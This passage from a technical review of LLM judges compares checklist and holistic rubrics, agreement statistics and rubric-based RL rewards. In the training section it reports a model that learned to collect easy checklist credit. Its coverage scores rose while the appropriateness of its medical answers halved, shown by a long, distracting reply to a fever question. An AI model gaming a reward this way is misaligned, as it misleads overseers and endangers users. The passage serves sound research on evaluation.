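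The age of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B can't fully explain the skew, because CheckEval's 12 judges included both models, also answered many questions per request, and still produced useful scores. In a pilot, Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference between asking one question at a time and asking several, though they grouped related questions together, which may have helped. With newer models, Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether the judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Reading the whole rubric cost about 45% less for the OpenAI and Google judges.

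Marking all the criteria in one request is therefore not always harmful, but a developer should compare it with separate requests on a sample that people have also marked. Prosa's judges also mark all of a conversation's criteria in one request. Their rankings could match even if the judges shared a tendency to answer "yes".

Huynh and colleagues also tested three sets of school essays, but with numerical ratings for each criterion instead of pass or fail. To combine the ratings, they ranked one essay above another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The table compares the best result for each method with human holistic scores.

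| Essay set | GPT-4o, holistic | GPT-4o, combined ratings | Llama, holistic | Llama, combined ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for an opinion | 0.437 | 0.401 | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Response to a story | 0.695 | 0.682 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Response to an excerpt | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |

The two methods gave similar results except on the argumentative essays, where they differed most with Llama. The cautious combining rule leaves a pair undecided whenever each essay is better on at least one criterion. The criteria for these essays also included spelling and grammar, which human raters were told to ignore in their holistic scores, so some of the gap comes from measuring different things.

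### Agreement with people on summaries and dialogue

On summaries and dialogue, judges agree more closely with people when they answer yes/no questions than when they give numeric scores. On SummEval, people rated news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval, in which the judge answers yes/no questions, with G-Eval, in which it gives a number for each quality. Across the 12 judges, the average rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.40 with G-Eval and 0.48 with CheckEval. The correlation was higher with CheckEval for all 12 judges, though by 0.02 or less for three of them. On dialogue, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.56, with gains for 10 of the 12 judges.

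These gains are modest compared with the large increase in agreement between judges. They also come from comparing yes/no questions with ratings on individual criteria, because G-Eval doesn't give one score for the whole text.

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a method called BINEVAL. A language model turns the task's instructions into yes/no questions, a judge answers each one independently, and the share of "yes" answers becomes the score. The method matched or beat G-Eval on summaries, dialogue and factual consistency. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a blog post about the paper, gives an average rank correlation of 0.563 on SummEval with Claude as the judge.

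BINEVAL led on coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval with GPT-4 led on relevance. The judge models differed, so it is hard to attribute these results to the format alone, although BINEVAL also beat G-Eval with the open model gpt-oss. The number of questions matters too. UniEval, an earlier method that asks one yes/no question per quality, had almost no correlation with people's ratings of fluency when gpt-oss was the judge.

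### Agreement with experts on specialized work

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared judges with experts on four benchmarks and found an advantage for a single score on most of its tasks. In the simplest method, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one score. On the two biology benchmarks, the alternative was for the judge to give a separate yes/no verdict on each item in a list, and a program added up the verdicts. On the other two, a language model split the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm chose their weights using 85 synthetic examples.

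The table gives the average error across five judge models as a share of the scale, calculated from the published results for each model.

| Task | Error with one score | Error with split criteria | Judges closer to experts with one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 12.9% | 15.6% | 5 of 5 |
| Whether a model complied with a harmful request | 11.9% | 25.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Records of agents trying to order DNA | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5 of 5 |
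| Written answers about biology techniques | 16.8% | 14.6% | 2 of 5 |

On the written biology answers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o agreed more closely with the experts when they gave one score, while GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed more closely when they graded separate items. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, with its error falling from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have difficulty applying many criteria at once. However, the benchmark has only 48 answers, and for every judge except Claude 3.5 Haiku the difference was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. All five models are now old, so current small models may not need the criteria separated.

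Splitting the question of whether a model complied with a harmful request into smaller criteria more than doubled the error relative to the human label, which counted how many of three people thought the model had complied. A response can meet several of the smaller criteria without complying, so adding them up may overstate compliance.

### Why the results differ

Yes/no questions have the clearest advantage in agreement on summaries and dialogue, except for relevance. A single score gives better agreement on InfoBench, RAND's essays, compliance with harmful requests and the DNA-ordering records. The researchers' methods explain some of these differences.

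The two studies differ in how finely their holistic scores can separate answers. In the CheckEval experiments, G-Eval returned one whole number from 1 to 5 for each quality, so many summaries tied, while a checklist of 20 yes/no questions can give 21 different scores. Huynh and colleagues used the probability-weighted mean for holistic scores, which breaks many such ties and so may have removed an advantage that a checklist has over whole-number scores.

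The studies also measured agreement differently. RAND measured the distance between the judge's score and the expert's, so a method that ranked every essay correctly but scored them all too low would do badly. The other studies mostly used rank correlations, which ignore such a shift. Some of the error with split criteria may therefore come from weights that fitted the synthetic examples but not the real ones. Better weights or an anchor set could correct that error without changing the verdicts.

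Huynh and colleagues also point to weighting, since people giving an overall score may not count every question equally. Unequal weighting could explain why the judges' yes/no answers matched the experts' holistic scores less well than the judges' holistic scores did. It can't explain low agreement on individual questions, which involve no weights.

Some qualities are also easier to split than others. A judge can check a summary's factual consistency one statement at a time, but has to consider the whole text to decide whether the summary covers what matters. This may be why relevance is the exception among the SummEval qualities.

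Even when a task is easy to split into checklist items, the items have to match what people are grading. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this by having LLM judges compare answers with a reference text. In one method, the judge listed the claims in the answer and checked each against the reference. In another, it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered them. The third used a holistic rubric. All three produced one label for the whole answer, such as "supported" or "partially supported".

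On questions that needed several parts in the answer, GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete answers when it listed the answer's own claims, 46.5% with the holistic rubric, and 87% when it listed the claims in the reference. An incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims, so checking only those claims doesn't reveal what is missing. The holistic prompt also mentioned completeness, unlike the original prompt for listing the answer's claims. But in a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6, the holistic rubric still did better than a claim-listing prompt that mentioned completeness.

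Listing the answer's claims worked at least as well as the holistic rubric for all four judges on answers that repeated common misconceptions. It also did slightly better on a sample of 60 answers that Zhang labeled by hand with a looser standard for completeness. The holistic rubric had done better under the original, stricter labels for these answers. The judges' verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so the looser standard alone reversed the result.

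The same choice affects the grading of advice about medicines. A judge that checks each statement in a reply against the package leaflet can catch a wrong maximum dose but may miss that the reply omits the alcohol warning. A checklist written from the leaflet catches the missing warning but, as in the cold remedy example, can miss a dangerous addition that no criterion covers.

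## What each format does when it is used to train a model

A rubric used for training changes the model, rather than only measuring it as a benchmark does. If the rubric gives 90% of the credit to a reply with a dangerous dose, training on it does little to correct the dose.

### How marks become a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program converts the judge's output into a number called the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward can be a pass share, a weighted sum or a holistic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge grades them all. The program then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

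$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Only differences in reward within the group affect training. A judge that scores every answer two points too low produces the same advantages as an accurate one, so the consistent harshness that caused so many wrong fails in the essay audit does no harm here. But if all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if the answers are all excellent or all dangerous.

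Partial ties also lose information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The formula gives each of the six an advantage of 0.47, and the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. Training moves the model away from the worst answer but gives it no information about which of the six is best.

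Pass/fail criteria easily produce ties between responses. Ten equally weighted criteria allow only 11 different rewards, whereas rating each criterion from 0 to 10 in whole numbers allows 101.

### True or false, or 0 to 10

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training the same models with both formats. A judge model marked each criterion separately, using either true/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10, and the reward was a weighted sum of the marks. The trained models were small, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. One judge was also small (Qwen2.5 3B), and the other was GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI. A still larger model graded the trained models on two medical and two scientific tests. Each cell of the table gives the score after training with true/false verdicts, followed by the score after training with ratings.

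| Trained model and judge | HealthBench | Other medical questions | ResearchQA | Other science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, small judge | 14.0 / 13.9 | 26.6 / 25.5 | 37.1 / 40.0 | 30.2 / 33.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, small judge | 26.0 / 25.2 | 31.3 / 31.5 | 55.8 / 55.5 | 51.6 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, larger judge | 15.8 / 16.4 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, larger judge | 26.1 / 26.9 | 32.1 / 32.6 | 55.7 / 58.9 | 52.2 / 52.0 |

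Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That count is weak evidence, because two equally good formats would produce a result at least this favorable to ratings about 23% of the time. The advantage is clearer with the larger judge, where ratings won seven of eight comparisons by an average of 1.1 points. With the smaller judge, they won three of eight. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, ratings won three of four.

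Ratings also reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups had identical rewards throughout. Ratings could therefore help mostly by adding a finer order within groups that already provided a training signal.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the finer rewards explain the better training, but another of their experiments shows that fewer ties can't be the whole explanation. When the small judge gave its true/false verdict before its explanation instead of after, ties became more common in all four settings, yet the trained models scored higher in all eight comparisons. With the larger judge, leaving out the explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69% in one medical setting, and the trained model did just as well.

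The order of verdict and explanation may also have affected the main comparison. The published true/false prompt lists the explanation first, while the rating prompt lists the score first. This difference is unlikely to explain the gains with the larger judge, since changing the order hardly affected that judge's results on average.

### Coherent marks and useful marks

In seven of eight settings, true/false verdicts followed from the judge's own written explanation more often than ratings did, as checked by a separate model. With the larger judge, verdicts were also more accurate than ratings in all four settings, measured against marks from three stronger models. Yet in most comparisons, training on that judge's ratings produced a better model than training on its verdicts.

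A judgment can be easy to justify without being useful for training. Suppose a criterion requires a reply about back pain to list five symptoms that call for a doctor. One reply lists four and another lists none. A judge can justify failing both, but the two replies then get the same credit. A judge that gives them 7 and 0 may be unable to explain why the first isn't a 6 or an 8, but the difference between the scores is still useful for training.

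Part of the gap in coherence comes from the test. An explanation that names one missing symptom fully supports a verdict of "false", but it supports only some of the scores from 0 to 10. The accuracy measures also differ, because a rating that is one point off still counts as 90% correct, while a wrong verdict counts as zero. This favors ratings, which makes the larger judge's lower accuracy on ratings more notable.

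### A sum of verdicts or one score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the same kind of rubric to train Qwen2.5 7B. A language model wrote a rubric for each medical or scientific question, usually with a reference answer as a guide. In the first version, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a separate verdict on each criterion, and a program added up the verdicts with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10.

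Both versions improved on the original model and on its developer's instruction-trained version. The single score gave the best results overall on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but they leave the choice to developers because a sum makes it easier to see where a reward came from.

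The study's best-known figures are relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These compare a single score given with a rubric to a 1 to 10 score given without one. They show that a rubric can improve training even when the judge returns only one number, but they don't measure the gap between one score and a sum. The gain was largest with the weakest judge. With Qwen 7B as the judge, the trained model scored 22.0% without a rubric and 26.7% with one. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 25.3% and 27.9%.

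### Collecting the easy criteria

When the reward is a sum, a model can raise it without improving on the point that matters most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this by training Qwen3 4B on medical questions and scoring its answers in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the checklists used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on physician-written criteria that were kept out of training. These measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example by making an emergency referral clear.

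| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of verdicts, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One score with the checklist in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |

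After training on the sum, the model covered more of the checklist, but its appropriateness fell by more than half. Measuring only coverage would have missed this decline.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The model trained on rewritten groups replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

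Length alone doesn't explain the decline. Lowering the limit on answer length made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. The training questions don't explain it either, because training the original model to imitate good answers from the same collection, without any reward, raised its appropriateness to 66.3.

The researchers attribute this to some criteria being much easier to meet than others. A model can add a reminder to drink fluids to almost any answer, and that reminder can earn as much credit as a correct decision about emergency care. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no credit for formatting or duplicates, but these changes didn't solve the problem.

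Grouping criteria conjunctively changes which improvement earns the most. Suppose the model meets each criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Under a sum, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward in proportion to the criterion's share of the weight. If the criterion belongs to group $k$, the rate becomes

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \ne i} p_j$$

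with $I_k$ again the group's criteria and $W_k$ their total weight.

In the medicine rubric, suppose the maximum dose, the single dose and the interval together carry three-tenths of the weight, and the model gets the maximum dose right 20% of the time and each of the other two right 90% of the time. If the three are scored separately and summed, improving any of them raises the expected reward at the same rate, 0.1. If they are grouped, so that the model earns the weight only when all three are right, the rate is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.24, for the maximum dose and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.05, for the single dose. The model then gains most by improving the maximum dose, which it gets wrong most often.

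Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single score with the checklist in view did slightly better, although it imposes no strict rule. Partial credit for each rewritten group, at 36.3, worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Under all of these rewards, no criterion earns a fixed amount by itself, and that seems to matter more than strictness.

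Larger groups of criteria bring back the problem of ties. Merging the whole rubric into one pass/fail requirement meant that, in about two-thirds of the groups of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward. Appropriateness was still 36.9, but coverage was 33.5, lower than with several groups of criteria.

None of the new rewards restored appropriateness to the original model's level. The scores from separate groups are still added together, so a model can still gain by including more material. What works also depends on the subject. In science, on a different test of appropriateness, grouping the original criteria or giving one score recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

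An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced these scores. On a separate set of answers that physicians had marked, it agreed with physicians slightly less than the average physician did (an F1 of 0.62, against 0.65). Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a clear decision. The choice of criteria is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline.

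### A violation that scores 4.99 out of 5

A single score avoids fixed credit for each criterion, but it makes the reward depend on how strictly the judge applies the rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3 4B with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. The model's HealthBench score was 25.7% before training and between 29.6% and 33.9% afterwards, depending on the judge.

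Two judges disagreed about an answer to the question of whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. According to the rubric, it was essential to state clearly that they should not, but the answer concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. These ratings are probability-weighted means, so GPT-4o-mini had put nearly all its probability on the top score.

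The rubric was explicit, so ambiguity can't explain the 4.99, which also fits a wider pattern. Of 25,600 answers, the researchers excluded about a quarter from training because their ratings were too far apart, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases.

This kind of leniency doesn't cancel out within each group, as a constant difference in severity would. An answer that respects the child's refusal can score at most 0.01 points more than the one that violates the rubric, and random variation in the ratings can easily hide a difference that small. A separate verdict on the essential criterion would have shown the violation, if the judge applied the criterion correctly. But if the verdicts were added into a total, points from other criteria could still have made up for the violation.

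Liu and colleagues tried to make the reward more reliable by combining two judges. They gave more weight to a judge's mean rating when the judge's probabilities were concentrated on one score. If the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale's range, they replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in the group, which made the answer's advantage zero.

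With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judges, the combined rating alone gave a HealthBench score of 33.0%, slightly below the 33.9% from the best single judge. Excluding disagreements raised it to 36.4%. The same exclusion with whole-number ratings gave 29.5%, so the finer ratings helped too.

The size of this improvement is uncertain. On half of the HealthBench prompts, the combined method scored 23.5% when the disagreement limit was 25% of the scale, 36.5% at 30% and 33.7% at 35%. Such large jumps between similar settings suggest that results may vary considerably by chance from one training run to another. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant across five training runs.

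Excluding disagreements can also remove the cases that matter most. The two ratings of the bone-marrow answer differ by 76% of the range, so the program would exclude it. Training would then neither reward the model for violating the rubric nor teach it to avoid the violation, even though one judge had detected it.

### Why the probability of "pass" is nearly a verdict

A developer can also try to get finer rewards from pass/fail criteria by using the judge's probability of "pass" instead of the verdict. If the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, the probability of "pass" is

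$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the logarithm of the probability of "pass" minus the logarithm of the probability of "fail". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that $d$ is often far from zero, and the formula then gives a value close to 0 or 1. In one group of answers, 23 of the 24 probabilities from Mistral 7B were near one end or the other.

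Suppose the judge is fairly sure that one reply meets a criterion ($d = 5$) and even surer about another ($d = 10$). The probabilities are 0.993 and 0.99995, a difference of less than 0.007. If the judge changes its verdict on some other criterion, that probability may fall from 0.99 to 0.01, a change almost 150 times as large. In practice, the number of passes determines most of the reward, and the probabilities mainly break ties.

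Using probabilities to break ties is still useful, because they keep much of the information about the order of the answers even when they fall close to pass or fail. Fan and colleagues measured how often the rewards correctly ranked a whole group of answers by the number of criteria each one actually met. With Mistral 7B on one dataset, plain verdicts ranked 31.4% of the groups correctly, and probabilities ranked 74.6% correctly. With the stronger Qwen3.6 27B, the figures were 62.8% and 85.1%.

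GRPO can also magnify these small differences, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers pass the same criteria, differences of a few thousandths become full-sized advantages. The model is then trained on the judge's confidence in its verdicts, which may have little relation to answer quality.

Using $d$ itself as the reward avoids the compression but lets one criterion with an extreme value outweigh several others. As a compromise, Fan and colleagues propose a program that divides all the values of $d$ for each group of answers into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. The program then moves any value outside the two medians to the nearer one and leaves the rest unchanged.

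The researchers trained Mistral 7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6 27B as the judge. On the benchmark WritingBench, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training with $d$, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with the limited values. The experiment didn't include plain pass/fail verdicts, so it doesn't show whether probabilities make a better reward.

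## Checks that show what a judge's scale means

Before relying on a judge's numbers, a developer can learn what they mean by having the judge grade a sample with both a pass/fail rubric and a numeric score. In a hypothetical example, a judge grades 100 answers to medical questions. It first marks each answer pass or fail on ten criteria, and an answer passes the checklist if it meets at least seven. In a separate request, the judge gives each answer a holistic score from 1 to 10, and an answer passes with a 7 or higher.

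### One hundred answers graded both ways

Sixty answers pass in both formats and 10 fail in both. Another 25 pass only by the score, and 5 pass only by the checklist. The formats agree on 70% of the answers, but that is little better than chance. The score passes 85% of the answers and the checklist 65%, so two unrelated graders with these pass rates would agree on 60.5% of them:

$$0.85 \times 0.65 + 0.15 \times 0.35 = 0.605 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.605}{1 - 0.605} = 0.24$$

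The direction of the conflicts helps explain the low kappa. If each of the 30 conflicts were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur only about 3 times in 10,000. The cut of 7 is therefore more lenient than the checklist's. The table shows results for other cuts.

| Cut for the score | Pass both | Pass only by score | Pass only by checklist | Fail both | Agreement | Kappa |
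|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 28 | 2 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 57 | 8 | 8 | 27 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 31 | 4 | 34 | 31 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With a cutoff of 8, each format passes 65% of the answers and is the stricter one in half of the conflicts. The kappa of 0.65 is uncertain by about 0.16 in either direction because the sample is small. It is also slightly inflated because the developer chose the cutoff to fit these answers.

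Sixteen conflicts remain, and no other cutoff leaves fewer, because the formats rank some answers differently. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help either, because a correction that never moves a higher score below a lower one can't change the order of the answers. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tests 17 ways of correcting judges' scores to match human ones. Fourteen significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after.

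Someone therefore has to read the 16 answers and work out which of the five causes of conflict applies to each. One of these answers is the medicine reply with the wrong maximum dose, which scored 3. Lowering the passing score to 3 would remove that conflict, but it would also pass nearly every other answer.

Changing the cut makes the formats agree more often, but it doesn't show that either one is right. Suppose pharmacists later find that 15 of the 57 answers that passed in both formats overlook a dangerous drug interaction. The formats' agreement would still be 0.84. Only human marks or verified outcomes can reveal such errors, so people should also mark some of the 84 answers on which the formats agree. A small sample offers limited reassurance, because even if 26% of those answers had the wrong verdict, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time.

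Comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones in the same kind of table shows whether the judge is too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, a judge and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers and agreed on 88.3% of them. Only the human raters accepted another 10.8%, and only the judge accepted the remaining 0.9%. The judge could reject a factually consistent answer for not being specific enough when a person would accept it. A judge that returns only labels has no cutoff to adjust, so the developer would have to change its instructions on how specific an answer must be.

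### Pass shares at each score

A more detailed table shows how answers with each score do on the checklist. Here are the same 100 answers:

| Score | Answers | Pass the checklist | Average pass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 42% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 60% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 65% |
| 7 | 20 | 3 (15%) | 58% |
| 8 | 30 | 26 (87%) | 83% |
| 9 | 24 | 21 (88%) | 84% |
| 10 | 11 | 10 (91%) | 86% |

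Most answers that this judge scores 7 meet fewer than seven of the ten criteria. The pass share rises much more from 7 to 8 than from 8 to 9, which explains why moving the cut by one point removed so many conflicts.

The share of answers that pass the rubric is almost the same at scores of 8, 9 and 10. The judge may be using these three numbers interchangeably, or it may be rewarding something the rubric doesn't cover, such as clarity. Scoring the answers again helps to show which. If many of the 8s become 10s and many of the 10s become 8s, the difference between them is mostly noise. If the scores stay the same, people can compare some 8s with some 10s to find out what the judge is rewarding.

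Answers that score 6 do better on the checklist than answers that score 7. With so few answers, this could be chance. If the six passes among these 26 answers were distributed at random, at least three would fall among the 6s about 11% of the time. If this reversal persisted in a larger sample, it would suggest that the judge penalizes something the checklist barely counts, such as one dangerous statement in an otherwise complete answer.

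A new model version or a different range can shift the scores, so the developer would have to grade the sample again after either change.

### Which agreement statistic to report

Researchers often publish several agreement statistics for the same judge, and readers may take them for independent evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that five common ones are identical for pass/fail verdicts. These are the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations (the last in its tau-b version, which allows for ties), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. If $a$ answers pass both ways, $d$ fail both ways, and $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of conflict, all five equal

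$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation applied to ranks. With only two labels, all the fails share one rank and all the passes share another. The ranks are then the labels shifted and stretched, which doesn't affect the correlation.

Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of answers. A pair has the same order under both formats if one answer passes in both and the other fails in both, which gives $ad$ pairs. A pair has opposite orders if one answer passes only in one format and the other answer passes only in the other format, which gives $bc$ pairs. The denominator adjusts for ties.

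In the example, phi is 0.28 and kappa is 0.24 with a cut of 7. The two have the same numerator apart from a factor of 2, but kappa's denominator brings it closer to zero when the pass rates differ. With a cut of 8, the pass rates match and both statistics are 0.65. Neither shows the direction of the conflicts, because swapping the 25 and the 5 would leave both unchanged. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the four counts as well.

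With scores, the statistics can differ. Suppose people give five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a judge gives the same answers 1, 7, 8, 10 and 9. Pearson's correlation is 0.85, Spearman's is 0.90, and Kendall's is 0.80. Pearson's depends on the distances between scores, so the judge's 1 affects it, while the other two depend only on the order. If scores of 7 or higher count as a pass, all three correlations of the pass/fail verdicts are 0.41. Kappa is lower, at 0.29, because the judge passes four answers and the people pass two.

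Correlation doesn't detect a judge that is harsher or more lenient than human raters by a constant amount, so it should be paired with a measure of agreement such as kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses both in sequence. A judge's scores must first have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus. The judge's average kappa with human raters must then be within one standard deviation of the average kappa between humans, which is 0.80.

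Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the marks are the same, because raters would then often agree by chance. In *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for transit kiosks, one of two human raters gave the top score to 89 of 100 items. Weighted kappa was only 0.25 between the two raters and near zero between this rater and the judge.

Kappa also depends on how researchers handle the label "cannot assess". In Rao and Callison-Burch's example of 100 verdicts, kappa is 0.42 if we leave out cases with that label, 0.39 if we count the label as a fail, and 0.37 if we treat it as a third category. The method of averaging across criteria can have a larger effect. They describe a rubric with a common criterion that has a kappa of 0.9 and a rare one that has 0.2. The average of the two is 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85 because most of them are on the common criterion.

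### Estimating the thresholds between scores

The table of pass shares depends on the checklist, so errors in the checklist affect it. The graded response model, which comes from educational testing, estimates how a judge uses its scale from the scores alone. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality $\theta$ and that the judge forms a noisy impression of it. The probability that the judge gives a score of at least $k$ is

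$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of $k$ or higher. A lenient judge has low thresholds. The gap between two neighboring thresholds is the range of quality covered by the score between them, so the judge rarely uses that score if the gap is narrow. The discrimination $\alpha$ measures how sharply the judge separates better answers from worse ones.

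Suppose quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge with a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of −1.4 for a 7 and −0.5 for an 8 would give about 85% of answers at least a 7 and 65% at least an 8, as in the example. An answer one standard deviation below average would have a 69% chance of getting at least a 7 and a 27% chance of getting at least an 8, so it would get exactly a 7 about 42% of the time.

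An answer one standard deviation above average would have a 0.95 probability of getting at least an 8. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead of 2, the probabilities for these two answers would be 0.44 and 0.68, and the judge's scores would be much less useful for telling which answer is better.

A single score per answer can't separate the answer's quality from the judge's quirks. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore scored each item with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version had its own thresholds and discrimination, but the item's quality was the same for all four.

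The researchers tested seven judges on summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and images. They first measured how much the estimated quality varied among items with the same score, and whether small edits to the prompt changed this variation. The standard deviation across the four versions had to be less than 10% of the average. The second measure was reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \text{average estimation error}}$$

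Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimated quality, and the estimation error is the variance that remains around each estimate. A reliability of 0.7 or more counted as acceptable.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but its results for coherence changed too much between prompts. All seven judges had low reliability, between 0.34 and 0.53, when they marked 0 or 1 for whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. A two-value scale can't show degrees of quality, but that doesn't fully explain the low reliability, because reliability was about 0.7 for another criterion marked 0 or 1.

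For three criteria that originally had three levels, using five levels raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. Seven levels brought no consistent further gain. More detailed instructions mainly made the judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

Choi and colleagues also compared the judges' estimates with human scores. For the coherence of summaries, the estimates rose steadily with the human scores. This suggests that the judges and the people were assessing the same quality on different scales, so converting between the scales could remove some of the disagreement. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates sometimes leveled off or fell as the human scores rose, so the judges may have been assessing something else. Even on text, the correlation with human scores was only 0.2 to 0.5, so much of the disagreement would remain after conversion.

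The model's $\theta$, labeled quality, measures whatever consistently raises the judge's scores. If a judge gives long answers higher scores under all four prompts, $\theta$ partly measures length.

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) fitted the same kind of model to several judges at once, with separate thresholds for each judge to allow for differences in severity. Across 100 randomly chosen panels of five judges, the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.543 for plain averaging and 0.568 for the model. Correcting only for the thresholds gave 0.551, and giving more weight to judges with higher discrimination accounted for most of the remaining gain. On translations, the correlation rose only from 0.434 to 0.439. Ahn acknowledges that the method inherits any bias all the judges share.

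Even when people and language models agree on estimated quality, they may also have trouble with different cases. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a related model separately to human and LLM ratings of 1,600 summaries and measured how far the ratings were from the model's predictions. The model accounts for each rater's severity and the difficulty of reaching each score.

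The rank correlation between three human experts and the seven larger LLM judges was 0.69 for estimated quality but only 0.09 for these deviations. In the main comparison, which included all the raters, the LLM judges had particular trouble with factual consistency, and the people with coherence. A developer therefore can't use disagreement among LLM judges alone to find the cases that people would consider difficult.

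### Scores against head-to-head preferences

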